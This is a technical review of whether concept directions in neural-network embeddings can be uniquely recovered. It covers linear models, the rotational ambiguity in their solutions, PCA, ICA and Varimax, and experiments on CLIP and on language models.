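# Identifiability of Concept Directions in Linear Models of Neural Embeddings

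## The linear model of embeddings and what recovering a concept means

A neural network converts each input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its later layers compute the output from that list. An embedding may hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person would name. Researchers who try to explain what networks compute therefore often model an embedding as a weighted sum of directions, each representing a concept. If this model is right, anyone who knows the directions can work out which concepts an embedding contains and can strengthen or delete individual concepts.

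Many sets of directions reconstruct the same embeddings equally well. A method can therefore reconstruct its data almost perfectly, and an analyst can plausibly name every direction it returns, even if none of those directions matches a concept that shaped the data. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it, apart from harmless ambiguities such as the order of the concepts. Without identifiability, a named direction may be a by-product of the method rather than a property of the network.

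### An embedding as a sum of concepts

Under the linear model, the embedding of a picture of an elephant next to a pink ball is roughly one vector for the elephant plus one for the ball. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From superposition to sparse codes* with a vision transformer, a common type of image network. They added the embedding of an elephant picture to that of a ball picture and compared the sum with the embedding of a picture showing both. Over ten further examples, the match was well above a baseline in embedding space (p < 10⁻⁵) but indistinguishable from the baseline in raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88), so the additivity comes from the network and not from the pictures.

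The embedding of a pink ball minus that of a ball is close to the embedding of a pink elephant minus that of an elephant. This shared difference is a concept direction, a vector that is added to an embedding in proportion to how strongly a concept is present. The amount added is called the loading. The embeddings of a pale pink ball and a bright pink ball would share the direction for pink but have different loadings on it.

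The linear model has a known gap, which is that adding color and shape vectors doesn't record which color belongs to which shape. As Klindt and colleagues note, the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same whether the triangle or the square is blue. A network that tells those two scenes apart must encode something more than the sum of these four vectors.

For a whole collection of inputs the model takes a compact form. Stack the embeddings of n inputs as the rows of a matrix A, and write

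A = ZCᵀ + E.

If each embedding has d numbers and there are k concepts, A has n rows and d columns. C has d rows and k columns. Each column of C is one concept direction, also called an atom, and the columns together form a dictionary. Z has n rows and k columns, and its entry in row i and column j is the loading of concept j in input i. E has the same shape as A and holds the noise, which is whatever the concepts do not explain. This notation follows *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied CLIP, a network that embeds images and captions in one shared space. In some of its experiments d was 512 and k was 50, so 50 loadings represented each image instead of 512 numbers. The analyst sees only A and has to work out both Z and C.

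### Why one set of embeddings has many decompositions

Take any invertible matrix Q with k rows and k columns. Replace the loadings Z with ZQ, and replace the directions C with CQ⁻ᵀ, where Q⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of Q. The product does not change:

(ZQ)(CQ⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = ZQQ⁻¹Cᵀ = ZCᵀ.

Since the noise term stays the same too, no measure of how well the model fits A can prefer one version to the other.

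A two-dimensional example shows how different concept directions can produce the same embedding. Let the concept directions be (1, 0) for "elephant" and (0, 1) for "pink", and let an input have loadings (2, 0), so that it contains an elephant and nothing pink. Its embedding is the point (2, 0). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (1/√2, 1/√2) and (−1/√2, 1/√2). With loadings (√2, −√2), these add up to (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), the same point. Under the new description, the input contains a positive amount of "elephant and pink together" and a negative amount of "pink without elephant". This description is less natural, but it fits the embedding equally well. More inputs do not help, because rotating every row of A to match the new directions leaves all the embeddings unchanged.

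Q can also skew the axes. With directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the purely pink point (0, 2) has loadings (−2, 2). This is an old problem in factor analysis, the statistical tradition this model comes from. As Zhao and colleagues recount, any rotation of the loadings in factor analysis gives the data the same likelihood, so analysts had to use another criterion to choose among rotations.

### Grades of identifiability

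How much an analysis has recovered depends on which matrices Q remain possible once all the assumptions are in place.

| Grade | Matrices Q that remain possible | What all solutions share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a linear map | any invertible matrix | the subspace that the directions span |
| Up to rotation | rotations and reflections | that subspace, and the distances between the loadings of different inputs |
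| Up to permutation and scale | reorderings, and stretches or flips of single axes | each direction as a line, and each loading in some unit |

Recovering the concepts, in the everyday sense, means reaching the bottom row. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) formalize this in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* They assume that an embedding e equals Dz, where z lists the true loadings and D is a square matrix of full rank. A discovery method outputs a matrix M, and it identifies the concepts if Me = PSz for every z, where P only reorders entries and S only rescales them. The remaining ambiguity is harmless because the order of concepts has no meaning, the scale is a choice of unit, and a few examples will show whether a flipped sign has turned a "dark" direction into a "bright" one.

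The columns of D are the vectors that concepts add to an embedding, while the rows of M are the vectors used to recover the loadings from it. The two differ whenever the concept directions are not perpendicular. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Recovering the loading of concept one without interference from concept two requires a vector perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), such as (1, −0.75). Taking the inner product with (1, 0) instead would add 0.6 units for every unit of concept two.

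A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to find a reading vector that predicts a concept label from embeddings. Its success is evidence that the concept is linearly separable. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports that linear separability holds widely in modern models but does not guarantee that the embedding moves in a consistent direction when the concept changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier work on probing that a probe's success also does not show that the network relies on the concept for its own predictions.

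### Subspaces, directions and loadings

An analysis can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. The subspace is the easiest to recover. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) defines its target so that any two solutions that give the same predictions on all tasks must span the same subspace, though their axes within it may differ by a rotation. The subspace is enough to delete a whole group of concepts from an embedding, because projecting it out gives the same result whichever axes are used. Identifying which concept in the group an image contains requires the individual directions.

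The directions in turn determine the loadings uniquely only if they are linearly independent, which requires k ≤ d. Ordinary least squares then gives one set of loadings for each embedding. But there may be far more concepts than dimensions. Storing more concept directions than the embedding has dimensions is called superposition, and it makes the loadings non-unique. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that when k > d, some non-zero sets of loadings produce the zero vector, and adding one of these to a solution leaves the embedding unchanged. In the plane, with the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the point (1, 1) has loadings (1, 1, 0) and equally (0, 0, 1). Even a perfect dictionary of directions therefore does not determine which concepts are present. And if the directions span the whole embedding space, recovering their subspace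 gives no information about which directions they are.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary and rebuilds each embedding from a few of its atoms. In the example, it would favour (0, 0, 1), which needs one atom, over (1, 1, 0), which needs two. Whether the favoured loadings are correct depends on whether the true loadings are sparse.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

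*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two guarantees that earlier work tended to treat as one. Statistical identifiability means that independent runs of a method on the same data distribution give the same answer, up to a named family of transformations such as rotations. Structural identifiability means that every run recovers the factors that generated the data, again up to such a family. Both definitions assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and both have a "near" version that tolerates a small error ε.

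Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If a permitted transformation relates each run's result to the truth, then undoing one transformation and applying the other relates the two results to each other. The converse is false, as principal component analysis shows. This method returns the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Suppose the concept directions are again (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with uncorrelated loadings of equal variance. Given enough data, every run returns the same two directions, the sum of the concept directions, (1.6, 0.8), and their difference, (0.4, −0.8), but neither is a concept direction.

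In practice, researchers can check whether different runs agree, but they cannot observe the true factors behind real images or text. Agreement is only weak evidence that the recovered directions are correct. But if two runs both reach the optimum and return dictionaries that differ by more than order, sign and scale, the method cannot be recovering the true directions in any strict sense.

### What training itself fixes

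The ambiguity so far concerns one fixed set of embeddings. Training adds a second ambiguity, because two networks that perform the same task may learn different embeddings. For a large class of models, these embeddings can differ by little more than a linear map.

The class contains models that compute probabilities as a softmax of inner products. The network turns an input x into an embedding f(x), each possible output y has its own vector g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Ordinary classifiers have this form, and so do language models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), where g(y) is called the token's unembedding. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves the result in a few lines.

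Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), assign the same probability to every output for every input. Pick two outputs y₁ and y₂ and divide their probabilities. The normalising sums cancel, and taking logarithms gives

(g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x).

Each pair of outputs gives one such equation. For d pairs, we can place the differences of output vectors in the columns of two square matrices, L and L′, and write the equations together as Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), and the matrix multiplying f(x) is the same for every input.

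The assumption is invertibility. This diversity condition requires at least d + 1 possible outputs whose difference vectors point in d independent directions. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions has more than enough outputs, but an image classifier with 1,000 classes and an embedding of 2,048 numbers has too few.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) analyze the case where the condition fails or the two models have different dimensions. Only the part of the embedding that affects the inner products is then linearly related between the models. The rest doesn't affect the output, so it can differ arbitrarily, even nonlinearly. They also show that the output probabilities determine some linear patterns, so either all models with the same output distribution have such a pattern or none do. For example, the vector from "easy"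 to "easiest" is parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest", within the part that affects the inner products, exactly when the log-ratios of the two pairs' probabilities are proportional across all contexts.

The algebra is the same as for Q, with embeddings in place of loadings and unembeddings in place of directions, because training constrains only their product. If the embeddings of one model are ZCᵀ and a matrix M maps them to those of another, the second set is Z(MC)ᵀ. The loadings stay the same and every concept direction is multiplied by M, so the training objective does not determine the angles between concept directions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the example of whitening a language model's hidden state, which means transforming it linearly so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Once the unembedding is refit,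 the token probabilities are unchanged, but two concept directions that were orthogonal before whitening may well not be orthogonal afterwards.

Directions for unrelated concepts in real models are often nearly perpendicular. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. In the paper's simplified model of language, gradient descent favours solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular, although other solutions would also satisfy the objective. If this explanation is right, an analysis that relies on perpendicularity depends on gradient descent having produced it in the network being studied.

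Behaviour does not uniquely determine a direction inside a single model either. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a hidden state to push the output towards some trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, for two models and five traits, that geometrically distinct vectors produced equivalent behaviour. The vectors did steer the output, but the experiments weaken the further claim that a vector represents a trait because it steers towards it.

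Nelson and colleagues measured how closely trained networks follow the theorem by fitting maps between the embeddings of two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. As a fraction of the embedding space's diameter, the average error was 0.131 for the best linear map, 0.150 for the best rigid map, and 0.219 for the best reordering of coordinates. They describe the linear alignment as excellent. It is clearly better than a reordering, but with an error of 13 percent of the diameter, the two sets of embeddings are still some distance from equal after mapping.

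Part of the reason may be that exact equality of outputs is a strong premise. Near-equality is not enough in general. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose output distributions become close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, without guaranteeing that their embeddings become similar. Models of this form also cannot reproduce the true distribution exactly because, as Marconato and colleagues observe, a softmax gives every sequence of text some probability, while many sequences never occur.

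The theorem also covers only the last embedding before the output, while much interpretability work looks at middle layers. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the network's outputs are identifiable, the embeddings of an earlier layer agree between runs up to a rigid transformation and an error that grows with how strongly the later layers stretch or compress distances. This error bound is hard to check in a real network.

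### From agreement between models to concepts in the data

Roeder and colleagues show statistical identifiability up to a linear map, which only relates one model's embeddings to another's. Their result would hold even if the embeddings had nothing to do with human concepts. Linking embeddings to hidden factors in the world requires an assumption about how the data are generated.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that inputs come from hidden variables through an unknown nonlinear but invertible process, and that the log-probabilities of the labels are linear in those variables, up to the normalising constant. If the embedding has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible loss has embeddings linear in the hidden variables, except for a component that the classifier's readout ignores. With fewer dimensions, the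 best solution is generically nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt ran a simulation in which the labels depended on eight dimensions, and varied the size of the embedding from two to ten. Below eight, a nonlinear encoder matched the true probabilities better than a linear one, and from eight upwards both matched them almost perfectly.

A linear embedding needs only as many dimensions as the labels use, however many concepts there are. If a thousand concepts influence the labels only through a hundred combinations, a hundred dimensions are enough, with the concepts in superposition. Klindt and colleagues had relied on an earlier theorem that assumed equal numbers of hidden variables and dimensions, and they conceded that this excluded superposition. The linearity may still seem partly assumed here, since the model assumes that the labels depend log-linearly on the hidden variables.

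For language models Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, avoid that assumption. They suppose that discrete hidden concepts c, linked to one another in any way, generate both a context x and the next token y, and that the context carries no information about the token beyond what the concepts carry. Their theorem states that the embedding is approximately

f(x) ≈ W·[log p(c | x)] + b,

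where the bracket is a long vector with one entry for each possible combination of concept values, W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Next-token prediction, in other words, yields the log-probabilities of the hidden concepts given the context, up to a linear map.

The proof again compares tokens. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | x) equals an average of log p(c | x) over combinations of concepts c, weighted by the probability of each combination given the token y, plus a term that depends only on y, minus a remainder. Subtracting the same expression for a reference token removes the normalising constant. The diversity condition then lets us solve for f(x) using d such differences.

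Getting rid of the remainder takes several assumptions:

- The model has learned the true next-token probabilities.
- Context and token together almost determine the concepts. The mapping from concepts to text need not be invertible, but the approximation tightens as it comes closer to being so.
- The distribution of concepts given a token changes only slightly between the tokens in the comparison.
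- For a given context, the log-probabilities of the concepts also change little between those tokens.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement of slow change across tokens is hard to verify. Because the matrix W comes from these same differences between tokens, the tokens must differ enough to carry information about the concepts but little enough for the remainder to vanish.

With 27 yes-or-no concepts, the bracketed vector has 2²⁷ entries, about 134 million, while W has only as many rows as the embedding has dimensions. The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* calls the linear map invertible. The text of the paper omits the word, which seems right, because a matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse.

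Even so, the theorem does imply concept directions. When two contexts differ in a single yes-or-no concept, and each context makes its concepts nearly certain, the difference between their embeddings lies along one fixed direction. This explains the "pink ball minus ball" pattern. On this account, a loading measures on a logarithmic scale how strongly the context supports the concept, not how much of the concept is present.

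To test this, Liu and colleagues computed the embedding differences between word pairs for 27 such concepts in Llama-2 and Pythia models. They also trained a linear classifier for each concept. Each classifier lined up with the difference vector of its own concept and much less with those of the other 26. Both came from the same word pairs, so the agreement within a concept is less surprising than the separation between concepts.

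The result applies only to the last layer and, like the others, leaves the concepts mixed by W. The training objective and the embeddings are not enough to unmix them. Unmixing them also requires loadings that are statistically independent or sparse, or else labels or paired examples.

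## Recovering directions from statistical independence

If an analyst has embeddings but no labels, and there are no more concepts than dimensions, one way to separate the concepts is to assume that they occur independently. Knowing whether a picture contains an elephant, for example, would then not help predict whether it contains anything pink.

### What principal and independent component analysis require

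Principal component analysis (PCA) can recover concept directions from loadings that are merely uncorrelated, provided that the variances of the loadings differ and the directions are perpendicular. Leemann and colleagues applied this classical result to concept discovery. In their equation e = Dz, let the columns of D be perpendicular unit vectors, and let M be the matrix that PCA returns. Then Me = Qz, where Q = MD is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The covariance matrix of z is a diagonal matrix Λ of variances, so the covariance matrix of Qz is QΛQᵀ. PCA makes this matrix diagonal, which forces every row of Q to be an eigenvector of Λ. If the variances all differ, those eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes, and Q can only reorder the loadings and flip their signs. If two variances are equal, any rotation between those two concepts also gives uncorrelated coordinates, so PCA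 cannot identify their individual directions.

Independent component analysis (ICA) does not require perpendicular directions or unequal variances. It does require the loadings to be fully independent, not just uncorrelated, and at most one of them may have a Gaussian distribution. Adapting a 1994 theorem by Pierre Comon, Leemann and colleagues show that under these conditions, any linear map that makes the coordinates independent recovers the loadings up to order and scale.

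ICA algorithms usually begin by centring and whitening the embeddings, which undoes the stretching and skewing and leaves only a rotation to find. In two dimensions, whitening reduces the unknown mixing matrix from four numbers to one angle. The algorithms then search for the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian, because a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the quantities themselves.

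ICA cannot recover the individual directions of two or more Gaussian loadings. Two independent Gaussian loadings with variance one have a joint density proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation therefore leaves the density unchanged, and the coordinates are independent along every pair of perpendicular axes. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, trace the general result to James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that, among distributions with independent coordinates, only the Gaussian is unchanged by every rotation. ICA can still recover every direction if only one loading is Gaussian, because only one perpendicular direction is left once it has found the others.

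Suppose two independent loadings each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the data lie at the four corners of a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the points coordinates (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). The two coordinates are still uncorrelated, so PCA cannot rule out the rotated axes. But ICA can, because the coordinates are dependent: one is zero exactly when the other is not.

### Varimax rotation

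Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, is an older way to use the same information. Psychologists used it for decades to make factors easier to interpret, while textbooks repeated the objection that all rotations fit equally well. Rohe and Zeng reply that this objection holds only for Gaussian factors. Louis Thurstone, a pioneer of factor analysis, had already advised analysts to look for "radial streaks" in scatter plots of pairs of factors. When most loadings are zero, most points lie near the origin or along a single axis, so the streaks lie along the axes. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in the principal components of 300,000 New York Times articles, and Varimax rotated them onto the axes.

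Zhao and colleagues applied the method to CLIP embeddings in 2025. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Scale the rows and columns of the embedding matrix A, to limit the influence of outliers.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the scaled matrix and keep the k strongest components, UΣVᵀ. U has one row per image, the columns of V are perpendicular directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of each.
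3. Find the rotation R for which UΣR has the highest Varimax score.
4. Take UΣR as the loadings and VR as the concept directions.

The rotation R cancels in the product of loadings and directions, as Q did earlier. The good reconstruction that Zhao and colleagues report therefore comes from the singular value decomposition and is not evidence for the rotation.

If y is the matrix of rotated loadings, with one row per input i and one column per concept j, the Varimax score is

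v = Σⱼ [ meanᵢ(yᵢⱼ⁴) − (meanᵢ(yᵢⱼ²))² ].

This is the variance of the squared loadings, summed over the concepts. It is high when a few inputs have large loadings on a concept and the rest have loadings near zero.

Zhao and colleagues model the concept directions as perpendicular. They prove that the expected score is highest at the true rotation, up to order and sign, if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the loadings within each input are independent of one another, and every loading has kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the average, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with heavier tails.

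*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) gives a formula that shows why kurtosis matters. If k independent loadings have mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ, the fourth-power part of the Varimax score has expected value 3k + (κ − 3)Σa⁴, where the sum runs over the entries a of the rotation between the estimated and true axes. The rest of the score is constant here. For two concepts, Σa⁴ is 2 when the axes are right and 1 when they are 45 degrees off.

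| Kurtosis of the loadings | Score with the true axes | Score with axes 45 degrees off |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |

Varimax finds the true axes when the loadings have kurtosis 9, but it scores every rotation the same when they have kurtosis 3. The plus-or-minus-one loadings above have kurtosis 1, and for them Varimax picks the axes furthest from the true ones. The ICA theorem still applies to these loadings, because it requires only that the loadings not be Gaussian.

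Rare concepts meet the condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that a loading that equals zero in more than five-sixths of inputs, but not in all of them, has kurtosis above 3, whatever values it takes in the rest. A common concept may fail the condition, because a yes-or-no concept present in a fraction p of the inputs has kurtosis 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is below 3 when p is between about 21 and 79 percent. The concept "outdoors" could easily fall in that range in a collection of photographs.

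Dependence between concepts causes a different failure. Suppose every jack-o'-lantern in a dataset appears against a dark background, and nothing else does. With equal loadings, the points form a single streak halfway between the two concept directions. Varimax aligns one axis with that streak and returns "dark jack-o'-lantern" as one concept.

A rotation can match at most one direction from any pair that is not perpendicular, such as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Rohe and Zeng avoid this restriction by rotating U, which is already whitened, and using an extra matrix to represent the angles and scales. Zhao and colleagues rotate UΣ instead because they want an orthogonal dictionary, which they consider easier to interpret. They also rescale the columns of A, so their directions must be perpendicular in the rescaled coordinates.

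This choice makes the theorem less powerful than it looks. Zhao and colleagues drop Rohe and Zeng's requirement of equal variances, but when the directions are perpendicular and the loadings are uncorrelated with unequal variances, PCA already identifies the concepts. In theory, rotation helps only when variances tie. In a finite sample it can also help when they nearly tie, since the principal components are then unstable. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found that rotation made concepts much more coherent. One rotated concept collected pictures of butterflies feeding on flowers, while its unrotated counterpart mixed furniture with animals. They showed two such comparisons and hand-picked one of them. Near-ties could explain the improvement, and there may well be some among 50 concepts. Alternatively, the assumptions may hold only roughly, in which case the theorem does not explain the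 improvement.

The proof uses centred loadings, but the published procedure scales the embeddings without centring them. Rohe and Zeng show that centring can matter, because independent loadings with non-zero means are not orthogonal, so no rotation of the singular vectors can reproduce them. Varimax also needs enough data. Han and Zhang prove that it fails when the number of inputs is of the order of k² or below and succeeds somewhat above that, with larger samples needed as the kurtosis approaches 3. For 50 concepts, k² is 2,500. The theorem does not specify the constants, so this is only a rough guide, but a dataset of a few thousand images is close to the limit.

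### Testing for preferred directions

Before applying a rotation, an analyst can test whether the distribution of embeddings has axes to recover. The null hypothesis of Zhao and colleagues' rotation test is that the distribution is rotationally invariant, meaning that it looks the same in every direction. They apply the test to the singular vectors U, whose columns all have the same variance, because raw embeddings could fail it merely by varying more in one direction than in another. They also drop the first singular vector, which mostly reflects the average embedding.

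The test simulates the null hypothesis by applying an independent random rotation to each row of U. This keeps the length of every row but scrambles its direction. If the null hypothesis is true, any statistic has the same distribution on the scrambled data as on the original. Repeating the procedure many times gives a reference distribution, and the p-value is the share of scrambled datasets with a statistic at least as high as the observed one. Because the lengths stay the same, a round cloud with a few very distant points does not cause a false positive.

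Zhao and colleagues use two statistics. The first is the average distance of the columns' kurtosis from the Gaussian value of 3, which measures non-Gaussianity along the existing axes. The second is the highest Varimax score that any rotation can reach, so it can also detect streaks between the axes.

For CLIP embeddings of the ImageNet validation images, both statistics fell well outside their reference distributions. In one control, a matrix of pure Gaussian noise gave p-values of 0.55 for kurtosis and 0.60 for Varimax. In the other, CLIP embeddings of 10,000 noise images gave 0.62 and 0.81. The second control is more informative because its results suggest that CLIP does not impose streaks on whatever it receives.

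This result can hold even when individual embedding coordinates look nearly Gaussian. *Covariance Structure and Coordinate Heterogeneity Govern Binary Quantization of Contrastive Embeddings* (2026) reports that coordinates fit a Gaussian with an R² of at least 0.9959 in every model it examined that was trained, like CLIP, to bring matching pairs together. A raw coordinate sums contributions from many concepts, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian even when the separate loadings are far from Gaussian. A measure of overall fit also gives little weight to the tails, where a rare concept would show up.

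Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the embeddings have preferred directions, but not how many there are, whether a person could name them, or whether the conditions for Varimax hold. Those conditions can fail even when the data are structured. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is an equal mixture of two Gaussian clouds, centred at +1 and −1 along one axis. The distribution is not round, yet its kurtosis along that axis is 2.5, too low for the identification theorem. Clusters are a realistic possibility in CLIP, since *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) argues that a mixture of clusters on a sphere describes its embeddings better than a single Gaussian does. Watermarks or near-duplicate photographs could also create preferred directions, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not handle structured noise.

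### Removing spurious concepts

If deleting a direction had the expected effect, that would be better evidence that the directions mean something. Zhao and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which a classifier can exploit an irrelevant cue. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is the background of water or land, which usually matches the type of bird. In iWildCam, the task is to classify animals into 182 classes, and the cue is the location of the camera trap. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is eyeglasses.

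They decomposed the CLIP embeddings into 50 concepts and compared each concept direction with text descriptions. On Waterbirds, they marked a concept as spurious if its best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds. They then set the loadings of the spurious concepts to zero, rebuilt the embeddings, and used CLIP to assign each image to the class whose name had the most similar text embedding. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the hardest combination of class and cue, such as waterbirds on land.

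| Dataset and measure (percent or percentage points) | Original embeddings | Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | Rebuilt without spurious concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 84.8 | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 38.1 | 39.0 | 60.7 |
| Waterbirds, gap | 46.7 | 46.5 | 28.9 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.23 | 3.83 | 18.8 |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 81.2 | 78.1 | 82.6 |
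| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 74.2 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| CelebA, gap | 7.0 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

The Waterbirds result is strong. Rebuilding from all 50 concepts changed almost nothing, so the 22.6-point gain in worst-group accuracy comes from the deletion, not the compression. On iWildCam, accuracy tripled, but macro-recall, which gives every class equal weight, rose only from 0.002 to 0.006. Predicting the same class for every image would score 1/182, or about 0.0055. CLIP may therefore have become more accurate by choosing common classes more often, rather than by recognising the animals better.

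On CelebA, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew from 7.0 to 7.5 points. Worst-group accuracy rose by 0.9 points, 0.7 of which came from the rebuilding alone. The embeddings rebuilt from all concepts had the smallest gap, 3.2 points, mostly because their average accuracy was lower.

Even on Waterbirds, the experiment is weaker evidence for individual directions than for the subspace they span, because deleting a group of concepts requires only the subspace. The researchers also had to know the spurious cue in advance to write the descriptions, and they report no comparison with deleting randomly chosen concepts.

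### Later tests of independent components

In 2026, Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA makes separately trained networks agree. Their baseline was the best reordering of the two networks' coordinates, and their target was the best rigid map, fitted with access to both sets of embeddings. ICA, applied without that matching information, closed 25 percent of the gap between baseline and target for Pythia-160M, 40 percent for a pair of image classifiers, and up to 59 percent for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. So ICA finds axes that recur across training runs, but leaves much of the rotation unresolved, especially in the language model.

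Runs can agree on incorrect axes, so Nelson and colleagues also used datasets with known factors. They trained ordinary autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and measured the extent to which each coordinate encoded a single factor. ICA raised this score from 0.34 to 0.79 on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robot arm.

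Nelson and colleagues isolated the effect of the choice of axes in an experiment with microscope images of cells. They whitened the image embeddings and then applied either ICA or a random rotation, which preserves all the information. They trained decision trees to detect whether a gene had been edited, and tested them on unseen plates of cells. Decision trees split on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit from axes that separate the relevant factor. For six genes, ICA beat the random rotation by 0.023 to 0.043 in area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. It beat whitened principal components by less, 0.004 to 0.025.

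Language models had seemed less suited to ICA. Early studies found that its directions were no more interpretable than those of sparse autoencoders, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) attribute this partly to poor implementations. On a million embeddings per layer from GPT-2 Small, the standard algorithm converged in only 2 of 12 layers. When they scaled every embedding to length one and accepted a layer once 95 percent of its components had stabilised, the number rose to 10. For the hardest layers, they reduced the number of components until the algorithm converged.

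Liu and Han then projected the embeddings of three small language models onto random directions, sparse autoencoder directions and ICA directions. The random projections were close to Gaussian, the autoencoder projections were less Gaussian, and the ICA projections were the least Gaussian. We would expect this pattern if the embeddings mixed many non-Gaussian loadings, but ICA selects for non-Gaussianity, so its projections would be strongly non-Gaussian in any case.

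Human inspection gives more independent support. Expert annotators labelled 150 randomly chosen components and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert tested these 127 labels by writing new prompts that should or should not activate each component. The tests supported 121 labels and partly supported the other 6. On a standard benchmark, classifiers restricted to a few ICA components performed about as well as those using sparse autoencoder features, and better than those using principal components.

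These results show that the components are readable and useful, but they don't show that the components are the concepts the model combines. Liu and Han also found that the most non-Gaussian components tended to respond to single words or short phrases, while components that depend on broad context were closer to Gaussian. ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions, so it may recover narrow concepts more easily than broad ones. It also can't return more components than the embedding has dimensions, which is far fewer than a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can hold.

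### Concepts that occur together

Some concepts are statistically dependent, such as height and weight, or the wing and head colours of birds. For such cases, Leemann and colleagues proposed two criteria in 2022 based on how concepts change an image instead of how often they occur together. Let g be the function that turns loadings z into an image. Its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, has one column per concept, which gives the rate at which each pixel changes with that concept.

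Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that different concepts affect different pixels in any given image, as the colour of a bird's wing and the colour of its legs do. The pixels each concept affects may vary between images. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) assumes only that the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal, so two concepts may affect the same pixels if the inner product of their effects is zero. "Independent" here refers to the effects on the image and does not restrict the distribution of the loadings.

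An analyst cannot differentiate the unknown process g, but can differentiate the encoder f that produced the embeddings. To connect f to g, Leemann and colleagues assume that the encoder is faithful, meaning that it satisfies e = Dz, as before, and that its output stays the same under every small change to the image that no concept could cause. The second requirement is demanding, and adversarial examples, which are images with slight pixel changes that alter a classifier's answer, suggest that many trained networks violate it.

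For a faithful encoder, the Jacobian of f has the structure of g, mixed by D. Under DMA, an invertible matrix M recovers the concepts up to order and scale if the rows of the product of M and this Jacobian are nonzero on disjoint sets of pixels at a single image. Any wrong mixture would combine the pixels of two concepts in one row and create an overlap. Leemann and colleagues find M by gradient descent on a loss that penalises overlap between rows after taking absolute values and scaling each row to length one.

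IMA needs more than one image. At a single image, orthogonal rows can be scaled to equal length, and every rotation then keeps them orthogonal. PCA has the same problem when variances are equal. Leemann and colleagues therefore require a second image at which the concepts' effects have changed in strength by different factors, so that only the true axes are orthogonal at both images. This condition fails in their example of a sky divided into left and right halves that always affect the image equally, so a division into upper and lower halves would fit just as well.

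The researchers first built two artificial datasets to check the theory. In one, three bars change colour and a fourth moves, all in separate regions and with equally strong effects. As predicted, DMA recovered the concepts perfectly and IMA failed. In the other, a single bar changes colour, width and vertical position, so the regions overlap. On this dataset IMA succeeded and DMA failed, also as predicted.

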